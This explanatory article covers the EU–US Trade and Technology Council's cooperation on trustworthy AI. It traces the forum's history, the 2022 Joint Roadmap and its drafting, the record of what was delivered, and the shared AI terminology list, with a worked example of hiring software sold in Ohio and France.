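# The EU–US Trade and Technology Council and its joint work on trustworthy AI

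## What was the Trade and Technology Council, and why did it take up AI?

The EU–US Trade and Technology Council (TTC) was a forum in which US cabinet members and senior members of the European Commission, the EU's executive, coordinated policy on trade and technology. It held six ministerial meetings between September 2021 and April 2024. Its texts were non-binding political statements. It covered many subjects besides AI, including export controls, semiconductors and charging systems for electric lorries. The EU was writing a law on AI while the United States relied mostly on voluntary guidance, and the officials who worked on AI wanted the two approaches to stay interoperable. This meant that rules and tests could differ, as long as a firm could comply with both sides' requirements and a regulator on one side could understand test results from the other.

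### From a failed trade deal to Pittsburgh

In 2013 the EU and the US opened negotiations on a full free trade agreement, the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP). *Transatlantic Trade & Technology*, a history and critique of the TTC that Echikson and Lilkov wrote for two think tanks, describes talks across 27 chapters that met opposition from trade unions, environmentalists and other campaigners. Europeans wanted protection for names such as Champagne and Parmesan, and feared an influx of chlorinated chicken. Support was already falling before the 2016 US election, and the first Trump administration ended the talks. In 2018 it put tariffs on European steel and aluminium under Section 232, a US law that allows tariffs on national security grounds, and the EU retaliated. A much older dispute over subsidies to Boeing and Airbus was still going on at the World Trade Organization.

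The Commission first suggested a trade and technology council in 2020, but the Trump administration ignored the offer. According to Echikson and Lilkov, Brussels intended the idea to be modest. A forum for talks would keep a channel open without the stakes of a trade agreement, and it would not threaten the EU's plans for digital regulation. Once Washington took an interest, it hoped to use the forum against China, which the Europeans did not want. *The Fifth Ministerial of the U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council*, a briefing from the Washington think tank CSIS, also describes the TTC as a way to repair the relationship, not a substitute for TTIP, since it offered neither tariff cuts nor market access.

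The Commission tried again weeks after Joe Biden's election. The European Commission's *A new EU-US agenda for global change* (2020) proposed the TTC, which was to develop compatible standards and regulatory approaches for new technologies. It also proposed a "Transatlantic AI Agreement" as a blueprint for regional and global standards, but the agreement did not come about. The leaders of both sides founded the TTC in Brussels on 15 June 2021. The European Council's *EU-US summit, Brussels, 15/06/2021* (2021) lists it as one of three trade initiatives, alongside others on civil aircraft and the steel and aluminium dispute. The White House's *Joint Statement—U.S.-European Union Summit Statement* (2021) mentions AI only once in the paragraphs that set up the forum, in brackets, as an example of a technology that needed cooperation on standards.

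The first meeting was nearly cancelled. Days earlier, the US had agreed to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, which cost France a large contract, and France called for the meeting to be called off. The ministers still met in Pittsburgh on 29 September 2021. AI, previously mentioned in a parenthesis, now had its own annex in the *U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council Inaugural Joint Statement* (2021), published by the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR). The two sides agreed that regulation should be proportionate to the risks of each use of AI, which is known as the risk-based approach. They opposed "rights-violating systems of social scoring", in which authorities rate people's conduct to control them. They also planned to discuss tools for measuring whether an AI system meets technical requirements such as accuracy and bias mitigation.

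The United States "notes" the Commission's proposed law, and the European Union "notes" the American work on a risk management framework. Neither side endorses the other's work or offers to change its own.

### How the forum worked

Five people chaired the TTC: Secretary of State Antony Blinken, Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo and Trade Representative Katherine Tai for the United States, and Commission Executive Vice-Presidents Margrethe Vestager and Valdis Dombrovskis for the EU. Echikson and Lilkov think the lack of a single leader on each side was a mistake because it scattered responsibility. They add that Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, felt sidelined and ignored the forum. "Ignored" is a little strong, since he joined the co-chairs at several meetings, though he did boycott the third in protest at US subsidies for green industry.

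Ten working groups, led by US agencies and Commission departments, worked under the co-chairs. They covered subjects including supply chains, export controls, investment screening and small firms' use of digital tools. Working Group 1, on technology standards, was responsible for AI, although Working Group 6, on the misuse of technology, covered social scoring. Because AI concerned several groups, the two sides set up a dedicated AI subgroup, which the White House's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2022) lists first among the results of the second meeting.

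Ministerials normally produced a joint statement. From the start, these statements included a proviso that cooperation would not affect either side's "regulatory autonomy", so they could not oblige Congress or the EU's legislators to change a rule. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council* (2024) notes that Congress had no formal part in approving the results, and raises the question of whether results that never enter US law can last.

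The European process had more steps. The Commission negotiated each joint statement, but the member states had to approve it as a "non-binding instrument". The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments and is not part of the TTC, describes the steps for the fourth meeting in *Preparation of the EU-US Trade and Technology Council* (2023). On 4 April 2023 the Commission told the member states' ambassadors that it intended to negotiate a statement. The Council authorised this on 25 April, the Commission circulated a draft on 3 May, and six specialist committees reviewed it. Final approval was on the Council's *List of 'A' Items* (2023) for 30 May, the day before the co-chairs adopted the text.

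EU member states could change the wording of joint statements. Agence Europe's *EU27 get agreement on softening language on China in joint statement* reports that several asked for references to China to be removed, and that the Commission persuaded Washington to drop some of them. A joint statement therefore had to be acceptable to both the American administration and 27 governments, which helps to explain its cautious wording.

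| Ministerial | Date | Place | Main results on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 September 2021 | Pittsburgh | Statement on AI; plan for a study of AI and the workforce |
| 2 | 15–16 May 2022 | Paris-Saclay | AI subgroup; start of work on a joint roadmap |
| 3 | 5 December 2022 | College Park, Maryland | Joint Roadmap on trustworthy AI; workforce study |
| 4 | 30–31 May 2023 | Luleå, Sweden | First edition of the Terminology list, with 65 terms; three expert groups |
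| 5 | 30 January 2024 | Washington, D.C. | No joint statement; talks on AI and the roadmap |
| 6 | 4–5 April 2024 | Leuven, Belgium | Second edition of the Terminology list; dialogue between the European AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute |

The two sides postponed the fifth meeting from December 2023 because of Blinken's schedule. Unlike the other meetings, it ended with separate readouts from each side. However, Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, lists a report on the roadmap under the meeting's date, with a commitment to interoperable AI rules.

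### Two side projects: jobs and joint research

Two of the AI products were separate from the work on rules. The first was an economic study, requested in Pittsburgh, of how AI would affect employment, wages and the distribution of job opportunities. The two sides later narrowed the fieldwork to recruitment and logistics. The USTR's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2022) announced the finished study in December 2022, with American and European case studies on both. The White House Council of Economic Advisers and the Commission wrote the study. Its main argument was that AI, unlike earlier automation, can take over non-routine tasks and so affects workers whom earlier machines had not. The study did not commit either side to a policy.

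The second was a research arrangement on AI for the public good, which the two sides signed on 27 January 2023. They had apparently hoped to sign sooner. The Council of the EU's *Revised draft EU-U.S. Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2022), dated six days before the College Park meeting, still has a sentence in square brackets announcing the signature for that day, and another bracket about pooling AI models and computing power. Both are missing from the final text, which promises only to bring experts together. The arrangement covered five fields:

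- extreme weather and climate forecasting
- health and medicine
- the running of electricity grids
- agriculture
- emergency response

More than a year later, the USTR's *U.S-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2024) reported "substantial progress" in weather, energy, emergency response and reconstruction. This progress consisted of the working groups defining milestones for deliverables. Health and agriculture were making "constructive progress". The statement names no finished model or data set.

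### A law on one side, guidance on the other

Most of the TTC's AI work dealt with a gap that was opening between EU and US regulation as the council began. The groundwork for the EU's approach came from the High-Level Expert Group on AI (HLEG), which the Commission appointed in 2018. Its 2019 ethics guidelines defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and set out seven requirements, including human oversight, transparency and non-discrimination. In 2020 it added a self-assessment checklist, ALTAI. Both were voluntary. In April 2021 the Commission proposed turning much of this into binding law through the EU AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. The Act bans a few uses of AI, places heavy obligations on "high-risk" ones and leaves most others alone.

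The US had no comparable general AI law. In October 2022 the White House published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding paper with five principles, including protection from algorithmic discrimination and access to a human alternative. In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory agency in the Department of Commerce, released version 1.0 of the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) that Congress had requested. The framework sorts an organisation's work into four functions, "govern", "map", "measure" and "manage", and leaves the choice of tests and thresholds to the organisation. An executive order of October 2023 imposed reporting duties on developers of the most powerful models. After the second Ministerial, Science|Business' *EU and US edge closer together on AI* (2022) described the two sides as having moved closer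 in the TTC while their domestic strategies remained "poles apart".

Take a firm that sells software for ranking job applicants to employers in both Ohio and France. Under the AI Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, recruitment software of this kind is high-risk. Before selling it in France the firm must:

- run a risk management process over the product's whole life
- examine its training data for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination
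- write technical documentation and build in automatic logs
- design the tool so that a person can oversee it and overrule it
- test its accuracy and robustness, and state the accuracy in the instructions for use
- assess its own conformity with the law, sign a declaration, affix the CE mark and register the tool in an EU database

Breaching these duties can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

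In Ohio the firm needs no such clearance. It may choose to follow the AI RMF, and a big customer may insist on it, but no authority will fine the firm if it doesn't. Federal employment discrimination law still applies to hiring decisions, whether or not software is involved. Some places have gone further. New York City, for example, requires a yearly independent bias audit of hiring software.

The firm runs into trouble when it tries to use the same evidence for both markets. Suppose the tool passes 50 of every 100 men and 42 of every 100 women. Under a 1978 rule of thumb used by American agencies, a group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The ratio here is 42/50, or 0.84, so the tool meets this standard, though an employer can still lose in court on other evidence. The AI Act has no such ratio. The European file has to show how the firm looked for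 bias in its data and what it did about it, and the 0.84 ratio doesn't show either.

Definitions can also cost money. Whether a simple scoring formula counts as "AI" makes little difference under optional guidance, but under the Act it determines whether the entire list of duties applies. The lists of what makes AI trustworthy also overlap only partly. Human oversight is one of the HLEG's seven requirements and a legal duty in the Act, but it is not among the seven characteristics in NIST's framework, which covers it elsewhere.

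The Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that compliance would cost roughly €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. These sums, which cover only the European rules, would hardly stop a large company. But a firm that cannot reuse its tests in another market has to pay for a second round for each product, and again after major changes, so a small vendor might stay out of one market. According to the Pittsburgh statement, the reason to act early was that regulatory barriers to trade "can be challenging to remove" once in place. In 2021 the AI Act was a proposal and the AI RMF did not yet exist, so both were still open to influence.

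### Why AI went to the standards group

Technical standards specify how to build, test or describe a product. Experts from industry, government and research draft them in committees, and following them is normally voluntary. Two global bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), run a joint committee on AI. CEN and CENELEC are their European counterparts, and the Commission has asked them to write the standards that will support the AI Act.

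The Act sets out what a high-risk system must achieve, such as an appropriate level of accuracy, and leaves much of the method to those European standards. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a firm that follows the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding part of the law. The hiring firm would therefore find much of the law's practical content in the standards.

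This gave the TTC something to work on without changing either side's legislation. The US has a seat in ISO and IEC through its national standards body but none in CEN or CENELEC. The European bodies can, however, adopt international standards as their own. If American and European experts agreed on a test for bias at ISO/IEC level, and CEN-CENELEC adopted it, the firm could run it once and use the result in both markets. At Paris-Saclay the two sides set up the Strategic Standardisation Information mechanism to exchange information about standards under development. The Joint Roadmap of December 2022 made cooperation in international standards bodies one of its aims.

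ISO's general vocabulary defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which in practice tends to mean the objectives of the organisation applying the standard. The AI Act is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, so a standard based on ISO's definition may need a good deal of rewriting before it can support the Act.

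## What did the 2022 Joint Roadmap promise, and what was delivered?

The *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI*, dated 1 December 2022, set out how the EU and US would work on such differences. Officials planned shared definitions, cooperation on standards, a public online collection of tests and a running record of AI risks. By the last ministerial meeting, in April 2024, they had published two editions of the definitions and reported some preparatory work on standards. The joint statements do not announce a collection of tests or a record of risks.

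### Three strands of work

Each strand had its own expert group. The terminology group was to compare how European, American and international texts use words such as risk, harm, bias and robustness, and work towards a shared understanding. The other strands depended on this work, because two laboratories cannot compare their measurements of "robustness" if they mean different things by it.

The group on standards and tools had the larger job of surveying the international AI standards that mattered to either side, checking how far each side took part in writing them, and picking some for cooperation, starting with trustworthiness, bias and risk management. The governments would bring experts together, encourage small firms and affected communities to take part, and perhaps cooperate on the research needed before a standard can be written, but they would not write the standards themselves.

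The same group was to build a "shared hub/repository" of metrics and methods. The Joint Roadmap took its definition of a tool from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies that had adopted a set of AI principles in 2019. The definition covers any structured method, whether technical, procedural or educational, that helps to make an AI application trustworthy, so a bias test, an audit procedure or a training course could qualify. The experts would first agree on criteria for what to include, and anyone would be able to consult the repository online. The firm selling hiring software in Ohio and France might have found a bias test there that experts on both sides considered sound, although passing it would not have counted as compliance with the AI Act.

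The risk group had two tasks:

- a tracker of existing and emerging risks, based on data about incidents and harms, which the experts would keep extending, for example to risks that arise when several AI systems interact
- interoperable tests and evaluations of AI risks

The officials divided this work into short-term and long-term objectives but did not give dates, set a budget or name an agency responsible for each task. Most of the short-term objectives are preparation, such as setting up the groups, writing work plans and agreeing on criteria. The long-term objectives include filling and maintaining the repository, creating benchmarks and forecasting future risks. The only objective on tracking is a short-term one, to settle its aims and method, and neither list includes building the tracker.

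### Why accuracy is not enough

In its most substantial technical argument, on testing, the Joint Roadmap argues that accuracy figures alone cannot show whether a system is acceptable to deploy, because that depends on where people use it and on the harms and benefits that could follow.

Suppose the hiring tool assesses 100 men and 100 women and judges 180 of the 200 correctly, an accuracy of 90 per cent. If 4 of its 20 mistakes concern men and 16 concern women, it judges 96 per cent of the men correctly but only 84 per cent of the women, a difference the overall figure does not show. The same 90 per cent accuracy may also be fine for suggesting vacancies to a jobseeker but unacceptable for rejecting candidates without a human check.

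The officials therefore wanted joint tests to cover other characteristics of trustworthiness as well as accuracy. They said such tests would be hard to design because the technology moves quickly, AI systems are built in many different ways, and large deep learning systems behave in complex ways and show "emergent capabilities". The roadmap is dated the day after OpenAI released ChatGPT and does not mention generative AI by name.

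### How the roadmap used the AI RMF and the AI Act

The officials drew mainly on the second draft of the AI RMF and on the proposed AI Act. The American influence shows in the passage on tools, where their stated purpose is to "map, measure, manage, and govern AI risks", the four functions of the AI RMF. The European side contributed the proposed Act, the work of the HLEG and its ALTAI checklist, which the terminology group was to consult.

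An appendix describes the two approaches without merging them. They treat risk similarly. In the draft AI RMF, risk combines the probability of an event with the size of its consequences. Under the proposed Act, whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose and on the severity and probability of possible harm. But the American definition includes good consequences as well as bad ones, so a risk can also be an opportunity, while the Act's test covers only harm.

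A larger difference is who decides how much risk is acceptable. The AI RMF is meant to help organisations decide this for themselves, and its draft defines "risk tolerance" as their readiness to bear risk to achieve their objectives. Under the Act, a firm with a high-risk system must meet the legal requirements whatever its own risk tolerance. A shared definition of "risk tolerance" would not remove that difference.

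NIST publishes its own tables, called crosswalks, that match parts of the AI RMF with their nearest equivalents in other texts. One that it issued with version 1.0 in January 2023 covers the proposed AI Act, the OECD principles and two American policy documents. Its row on fairness matches the AI RMF characteristic "fair, with harmful bias managed" with non-discrimination, diversity and fairness, and data governance on the European side.

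The hiring firm could use this row to find the European requirements related to its American work on bias, but not to prove compliance, because a crosswalk matches topics without comparing how demanding the rules are. NIST had included an early version of this comparison in a March 2022 draft of the AI RMF, before the roadmap existed, so the crosswalk should not count as something the TTC delivered.

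### How the text handled the legal difference

The officials named three matters on which the two sides "may have different views":

- who is responsible for assessing risk
- whether the law should make someone responsible for setting up a risk management system
- how to balance regulation against voluntary measures

The second point concerns a duty to manage risk in advance, not liability for damage afterwards. The roadmap settles none of the three points, relying instead on shared values and technical work that both sides could use whatever their laws required.

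Several reservations in the roadmap protect each side's freedom to legislate. The officials intended all the activities to be compatible with both sides' regulatory and legislative plans. They promised to support international standards "without prejudice" to the needs of their legal systems. They also wrote that the choice of metrics for the repository would not "constrain or prejudge the regulatory activities" of either party. That last assurance applies only to the repository, while the other activities are covered by the softer statement of intended compatibility.

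### What changed in November 2022

The German news service Table.Media published two leaked drafts that show how officials arrived at this wording. The Council of the European Union's *Submission of the (draft) EU-US Joint Statement* (2022) contains the earlier draft of the roadmap, with edits up to 7 November. The later draft, also from the Council, has the text as of 25 November.

On 7 November, the list of disagreements did not include the balance between regulation and voluntary measures, probably the biggest difference between the two systems. By 25 November it did, and the sentence on compatibility with each side's legislation was there too. In the same weeks, the negotiators cut a reference in the passage on accuracy to the "applicable legal framework" as something to consider when judging a system. They were apparently moving references to the law from the technical passages to the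 reservations.

By 25 November only two points in the roadmap text were still in brackets, both concerning those reservations. The EU wanted the word "regulatory" in the clause on the repository, and the final text includes it. The United States wanted to limit the "without prejudice" clause to legal needs "in relation to standardisation", words that had been in the earlier draft but had since been dropped. The final text omits them, so the EU kept a broader reservation for its legal system. This mattered to the EU because the AI Act was still going through the legislative process. The member states' governments agreed their position on it on 6 December, the day after the College Park meeting.

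The plans for practical work changed too:

| Subject | Draft of 7 November | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Record of risks | A "catalog" of risks and risk categories | A "tracker" that also draws on data about incidents and harms |
| Testing | Develop testbeds and run interoperable benchmarks | Create benchmarks and evaluations; no testbeds |
| Repository | Accessible online | Openly and publicly accessible online |
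| International standards | Use them "as appropriate" | Use them, as appropriate, as the basis for technical regulations, conformity assessments and regional standards |
| Experts | Promote participation in "respective regional standardisation efforts" | Promote participation in international standards bodies |

The last change may have hurt American firms, since the United States has no seat in CEN and CENELEC, Europe's regional standards bodies. The earlier wording was loose and might have meant only that each side would encourage its own experts at home. But the final text does not specifically promise to open the European committees to Americans. The stronger commitment to international standards offered a less direct way to influence European ones.

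The Council of the European Union's *Summary Record, Permanent Representatives Committee* (2023) shows that the member states' ambassadors postponed a decision on the joint statement, although one draft has circulated with a label saying they rejected it. They discussed the statement on 30 November and again on 1 December, and each time decided to return to it once they had a revised text. A third revision was due for approval on 2 December, but the item was withdrawn. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2022) shows that all delegations approved that revision in writing on 5 December, the day of the Ministerial.

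The record includes no reasons for the delay, so we cannot tell what the ambassadors objected to or whether it concerned AI. AI does not seem the most likely cause. The draft of 29 November had unresolved passages on Russian disinformation, China's economic policies, health data and the Inflation Reduction Act, the US law whose green subsidies had angered Europeans. According to Agence Europe's *Europeans get impatient over US Inflation Reduction Act*, the Commission had briefed the ambassadors on 23 November about talks on that law, which had made no concrete progress after three meetings. DW's *US and EU reach stalemate on green subsidies* (2022) describes the dispute as overshadowing the Ministerial. Neither report explains why the ambassadors wanted a new text.

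### Would it interfere with regulation?

In their *EU and U.S. consumer and digital groups response to the Joint Roadmap*, TACD, a transatlantic forum of consumer organisations, and BEUC, the umbrella body for European ones, asked policymakers to make sure that the roadmap did not interfere with how the EU or the US regulates AI. They were concerned about people's privacy and their ability to make their own decisions and hold a business responsible when something goes wrong.

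The groups' concern was reasonable, though it depended on the two sides achieving something on standards. The reservations answer it fairly well on paper, since the roadmap is not binding and does not require legislators to weaken any rule. But the roadmap was meant to influence the technical standards on which the AI Act relies. If American and European officials had steered experts towards a weak international test for bias, and the European bodies had then adopted it, the test could have reduced people's protection without any change to the Act. The phrase about not prejudging regulation would not have prevented this, since it covers only the repository.

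The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, was more worried that they would not. Omaar's *The U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council’s Joint AI Roadmap Provides Practical Steps* called the roadmap "a solid effort" to turn the general ideas of the Pittsburgh meeting into concrete work. Omaar thought the two sides were trying to make their policies interoperable through a common understanding of key terms, not to harmonise their regulation. Omaar saw cooperation on standards as the main test of whether the TTC could deliver, and accused Europe of excluding experts from foreign firms that had long contributed to its standards. The change from "regional" to "international" bodies in the drafts suggests that this problem was not close to being solved.

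### What the two sides delivered

At Luleå in May 2023, the co-chairs reported that the three expert groups were at work and had produced the first edition of the Terminology list. The groups had also mapped each side's involvement in AI standardisation, which was meant to help the two sides find standards of mutual interest. The co-chairs added generative AI to the roadmap's work and announced plans for a "catalogue" of existing and emerging risks. Negotiators had replaced that word with "tracker" six months earlier.

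In the next joint statement, in April 2024, the co-chairs announced the second edition of the Terminology list. They also expected the new dialogue between the European AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute to help implement the roadmap, so that work was evidently unfinished after 16 months.

The table compares the main promises with the results in the joint statements of May 2023 and April 2024.

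| Promise | Term | Result in the joint statements |
|---|---|---|
| Set up three expert groups | Short | Done by May 2023 |
| Write a work plan for each group | Short | No plan announced |
| Compare terms in EU, US and international texts | Short | Published: first edition of the Terminology list, May 2023 |
| Develop or revise the shared terms | Long | Published: second edition, April 2024 |
| Survey international standards and each side's part in them | Short | Mapping of involvement reported in May 2023 |
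| Choose standards for cooperation | Short | No AI standard named |
| Agree on criteria and a process for selecting tools | Short | None announced |
| Fill and maintain the public repository | Long | None announced |
| Settle the aims and method of risk tracking | Short | None announced; catalogue of risks planned in May 2023 |
| Create benchmarks and evaluations of AI risks | Long | None announced |
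| Forecast future risks | Long | None announced |
| Review progress and update the roadmap if needed | Long | Generative AI added to the work; no revised roadmap announced |

Where an entry is "none announced", the experts may still have exchanged drafts or agreed on methods that the co-chairs did not think worth mentioning. This is plausible for work plans and selection criteria, which are internal papers, but much less so for the repository, which was supposed to be open to anyone online and which the co-chairs would have had every reason to advertise.

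The OECD opened a public catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI and a monitor of AI incidents in 2023. Both resemble what the roadmap describes, but they are the OECD's own projects. The roadmap said that its planned repository could add to "ongoing OECD efforts". The OECD's catalogue may have made a second one seem unnecessary, although the co-chairs never gave that as a reason.

Cost may be a simpler explanation for the uneven record. A small group of officials can compile a list of definitions from existing documents and publish it once. A repository or a tracker needs staff to collect, check and update entries for years, and the roadmap provided no money for that.

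## How were the shared AI definitions made, and what did they leave out?

The two sides came closer to finishing the shared definitions than any other part of the Joint Roadmap. The first edition of the *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, which the Trade and Technology Council's co-chairs presented at Luleå in May 2023, defined 65 terms. For the second edition, issued at Leuven in April 2024, the experts amended 24 of these and added 13. Much of the result is serviceable technical vocabulary, but the experts never defined "risk" or "harm", which the roadmap had named as key terms.

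### How the experts worked

The second edition of *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* credits six experts. Jesse Dunietz, Reva Schwartz and Elham Tabassi worked at NIST. The experts on the European side were Irina Orssich of DG CNECT, the Commission's digital department; Andrea Renda of the Brussels think tank CEPS; and Gry Hasselbalch of InTouchAI.eu, an EU-funded project that promotes the European approach to AI abroad.

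The working group had made the first edition as follows:

1. The experts picked candidate terms by asking two questions. Is the term essential to understanding a risk-based approach to AI? Would defining it advance EU–US cooperation?
2. They sorted the candidates. A "foundational" term was one that both sides considered relevant and had already defined. A "pending" term was one whose definition they could not touch because a law or other official process on one side was settling it.
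3. For each foundational term they put an EU definition beside a US one, with the source of each.
4. They chose one of the two, combined them or wrote their own.

The drafters credited 36 of the 65 final definitions to a single existing text each, labelled 14 as combinations of sources and called 15 their own, though most of those 15 also draw on earlier sources.

| Cluster | Terms in 2023 | Examples | Added in 2024 |
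|---|---|---|---|
| AI lifecycle | 21 | data poisoning, machine learning, profiling | 8 |
| Measurement | 6 | accuracy, validation | 0 |
| Technical system attributes | 15 | algorithm, large language model | 2 |
| Governance | 2 | auditability, standard | 0 |
| Trustworthy | 21 | bias, robustness, safety | 3 |

The EU and US columns often do not give each side's official position. For "profiling", both columns quote the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. For "chatbot", the EU definition comes from the Oxford English Dictionary and the US one from a Council of Europe glossary. The US definition of "model training" comes from the website of C3.ai, a software company.

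The experts also did not strictly follow their own rule that both sides must already have defined a foundational term. In 27 of the 65 entries, only one column contains a definition, and in 22 of those it is the American one. (Two of the 27 name a source in the other column without quoting it.) All five entries on testing and evaluation, for example, take their definitions from the US National Security Commission on AI, a temporary body that advised Congress and the president. For these terms, the experts used the only definition they had, with no documented transatlantic difference to reconcile.

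### What changed in the second edition

The European Commission (2023) and NIST invited outside comments between 27 October and 24 November 2023 and received 34 contributions. The experts removed irrelevant comments and those about pending terms. The remaining comments addressed 41 of the 65 definitions. The experts revised 21 of these, considered changes to six more and rejected the proposals for the other 14 because those proposals did not meet the criteria. In the end, 24 definitions changed.

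Nine of the 13 new terms, including "prompt" and "confabulation", came from the comments and the experts' discussions. "Confabulation" was the experts' preferred word for an AI system's plausible but false answers. The other four had been pending: "AI system" (listed in 2023 as "artificial intelligence"), "life cycle of an AI system", "training data" and "deep fake".

Some of the revisions fixed faults. In 2023 the experts defined a model as a function that takes features and predicts labels, which suits a program that sorts job applicants but not one that writes text. The 2024 definition covers any component that turns inputs into outputs to do a system's core task, such as predicting the next word. The 2023 entry on large language models also divided them into "generative" and "discriminatory". This was presumably a slip for "discriminative", the technical word for models that classify,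 and it is gone from the 2024 text.

The second edition lists "deep learning" among the amended terms, but its tables contain no new definition of it. The experts dropped the EU and US columns, so readers can no longer see each side's starting point.

### Four definitions

The EU column defines "safety" as preventing accidents in machine learning, meaning unintended harmful behaviour that can arise when developers specify the wrong objective. The experts credited this definition to a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues at American companies and universities. The US column uses a sentence from ISO/IEC TS 5723, an international specification, requiring that, under defined conditions, an AI system should not endanger human life, health, property or the environment.

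The experts adopted the ISO/IEC definition of safety unchanged. This was reasonable, since it covers dangers from any cause and NIST was already using it in the AI RMF. But the AI Act also protects fundamental rights, which the definition does not mention. The hiring tool from the earlier examples could unfairly reject women without endangering anyone's life or health. It would then be "safe" under the shared definition but could still violate European law.

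For "trustworthy AI", by contrast, the experts combined the HLEG's three components (lawful, ethical and robust) with NIST's list of characteristics, such as safe, secure, explainable and fair. In 2024 they added a sentence on human rights and democratic values. Combining the texts avoided a dispute but settled little. "Lawful" comes only from the European side, and the roadmap's own appendix describes the AI RMF as "law- and regulation-agnostic". Since "lawful" means complying with all applicable laws, the same hiring tool could be trustworthy in Ohio but not in France. The experts did not explain whether a system must have every characteristic or what to do when two of them conflict. The combined definition also omits human oversight, which the AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

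The second edition clearly handles "bias" better than the first. The 2023 entry for "AI (or algorithmic) bias" opened by defining *harmful* AI bias, and a separate entry for "harmful bias" dealt largely with people's unconscious prejudices. The 2024 edition defines bias as an AI system's differential treatment of groups, and harmful bias as bias with negative effects such as unfair or discriminatory outcomes. Bias can therefore include differences in treatment that hurt nobody, or that developers introduce on purpose to help a disadvantaged group.

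The shared definition still doesn't settle whether the hiring firm has a problem. The firm's tool passes a smaller share of women than of men. If it applies the same formula to everyone, this could count as differential treatment or as equal treatment with different results. Discrimination law in both the EU and the US distinguishes between these, but the shared definition does not. The related entry on "discrimination" gives ethnicity, culture and religion as examples, while the EU column of 2023 had also named sex, disability, age and sexual orientation. The words "such as" keep the new list open, but dropping sex is odd in a definition that people may apply to hiring.

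The experts copied the OECD's revised definition of "AI system", which OECD members had approved in November 2023. Under that definition, an AI system is a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. The definition in Article 3 of the AI Act is nearly identical. The OECD adds in a separate sentence that systems vary in their autonomy and in how far they adapt after deployment. EU legislators put both points in the definition itself, which covers systems that are designed to work with varying levels of autonomy and "may" adapt. Adaptation is therefore optional, but some autonomy seems to be necessary. Few products will meet one definition but not the other.

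This is the list's best case of real agreement, but the agreement was reached outside the TTC, whose experts recorded the outcome. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how the OECD revised its definition with the draft AI Act in view, and how the Act's final wording then moved towards the OECD's.

Similar wording also does not guarantee the same meaning in practice. The Commission stressed that its February 2025 guidelines on the Act's definition were not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice could give a binding interpretation, as the Law Society of Ireland's *EU expands on AI definitions under act* (2025) reports. American federal law also has its own definitions. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) reports that many proposed federal bills use a definition from a 2018 defence act, which gives five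 alternative descriptions of AI, or one from a 2020 act, which builds on the OECD's earlier text, or both.

### The missing terms

An annex to the first edition lists 41 pending terms. They include:

- **the technology itself:** artificial intelligence, artificial general intelligence (AGI), generative AI, foundation models
- **what can go wrong:** risk, harm, incident, misuse
- **who is responsible:** provider, developer, importer, distributor, operator, user
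- **sensitive uses:** emotion recognition, remote biometric identification, subliminal techniques
- **changes to a product:** substantial modification, recall

Legal duties tend to depend on words like these. The hiring firm can probably manage without an official definition of "neural network", but it needs to know whether it is the "provider" of its tool and whether retraining the tool counts as a "substantial modification". The experts gave no guidance on either question.

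Four of the pending terms moved into the second edition, leaving out 37, including risk and harm. The experts said they had reviewed the pending terms but did not explain each decision. Some gaps remained. For example, they defined prompts as inputs to a generative AI system without defining generative AI.

The roadmap had named "risk threshold" and "interpretability" as key terms, but the experts neither defined them nor marked them as pending. The same is true of "transparency", which appears only as the opposite of "opacity". "Validation", however, is both defined and marked as pending.

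### Was non-interference a good reason?

The experts gave one reason for the omissions, which was that they did not want to interfere with terms that legislators were still discussing.

This was a good reason in May 2023, because the European Parliament was two weeks away from voting on its version of the AI Act, and the two sides disagreed about the definition of AI, as did people within the EU. The American government had sent an informal diplomatic document, the *U.S. Non-Paper regarding the September 2022 Revisions* (2022), which linked its comments on the draft to cooperation in the TTC. CEPA's *US and Europe look set to clash over artificial intelligence* reports that it wanted a narrower definition of AI. A joint definition published during that debate could easily have looked like lobbying.

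Consumer organisations had argued in *The consumer perspective on the joint EU US roadmap on AI* (2023) that the TTC was the wrong forum for legally defined concepts. They pointed out that EU product law already defined "safety" and "risk", that national laws defined "harm", and that only the Court of Justice could interpret EU legislation. They also worried that a narrow definition of bias might miss some kinds of discrimination that EU law covers. The experts partly met these objections by leaving risk and harm undefined, but they still defined safety and bias.

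By April 2024 the reason was much weaker. The Parliament had approved the final text of the AI Act in March, and the experts cited that text as their source for "deep fake" and "training data". The same article of the Act also defines "risk", so the experts could have used that definition too.

The case for leaving "harm" undefined is stronger, because the final Act uses the word without defining it. Leaving AGI undefined is puzzling, because neither the 2021 proposal nor the final Act defines it, and the experts did not identify the process that was supposed to define it.

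### How far apart are the definitions of risk?

The final versions of the AI Act and the AI RMF still define risk differently, as the roadmap's appendix had noted of the drafts. Article 3 of the AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, while version 1.0 of the AI RMF counts good consequences as well as bad ones.

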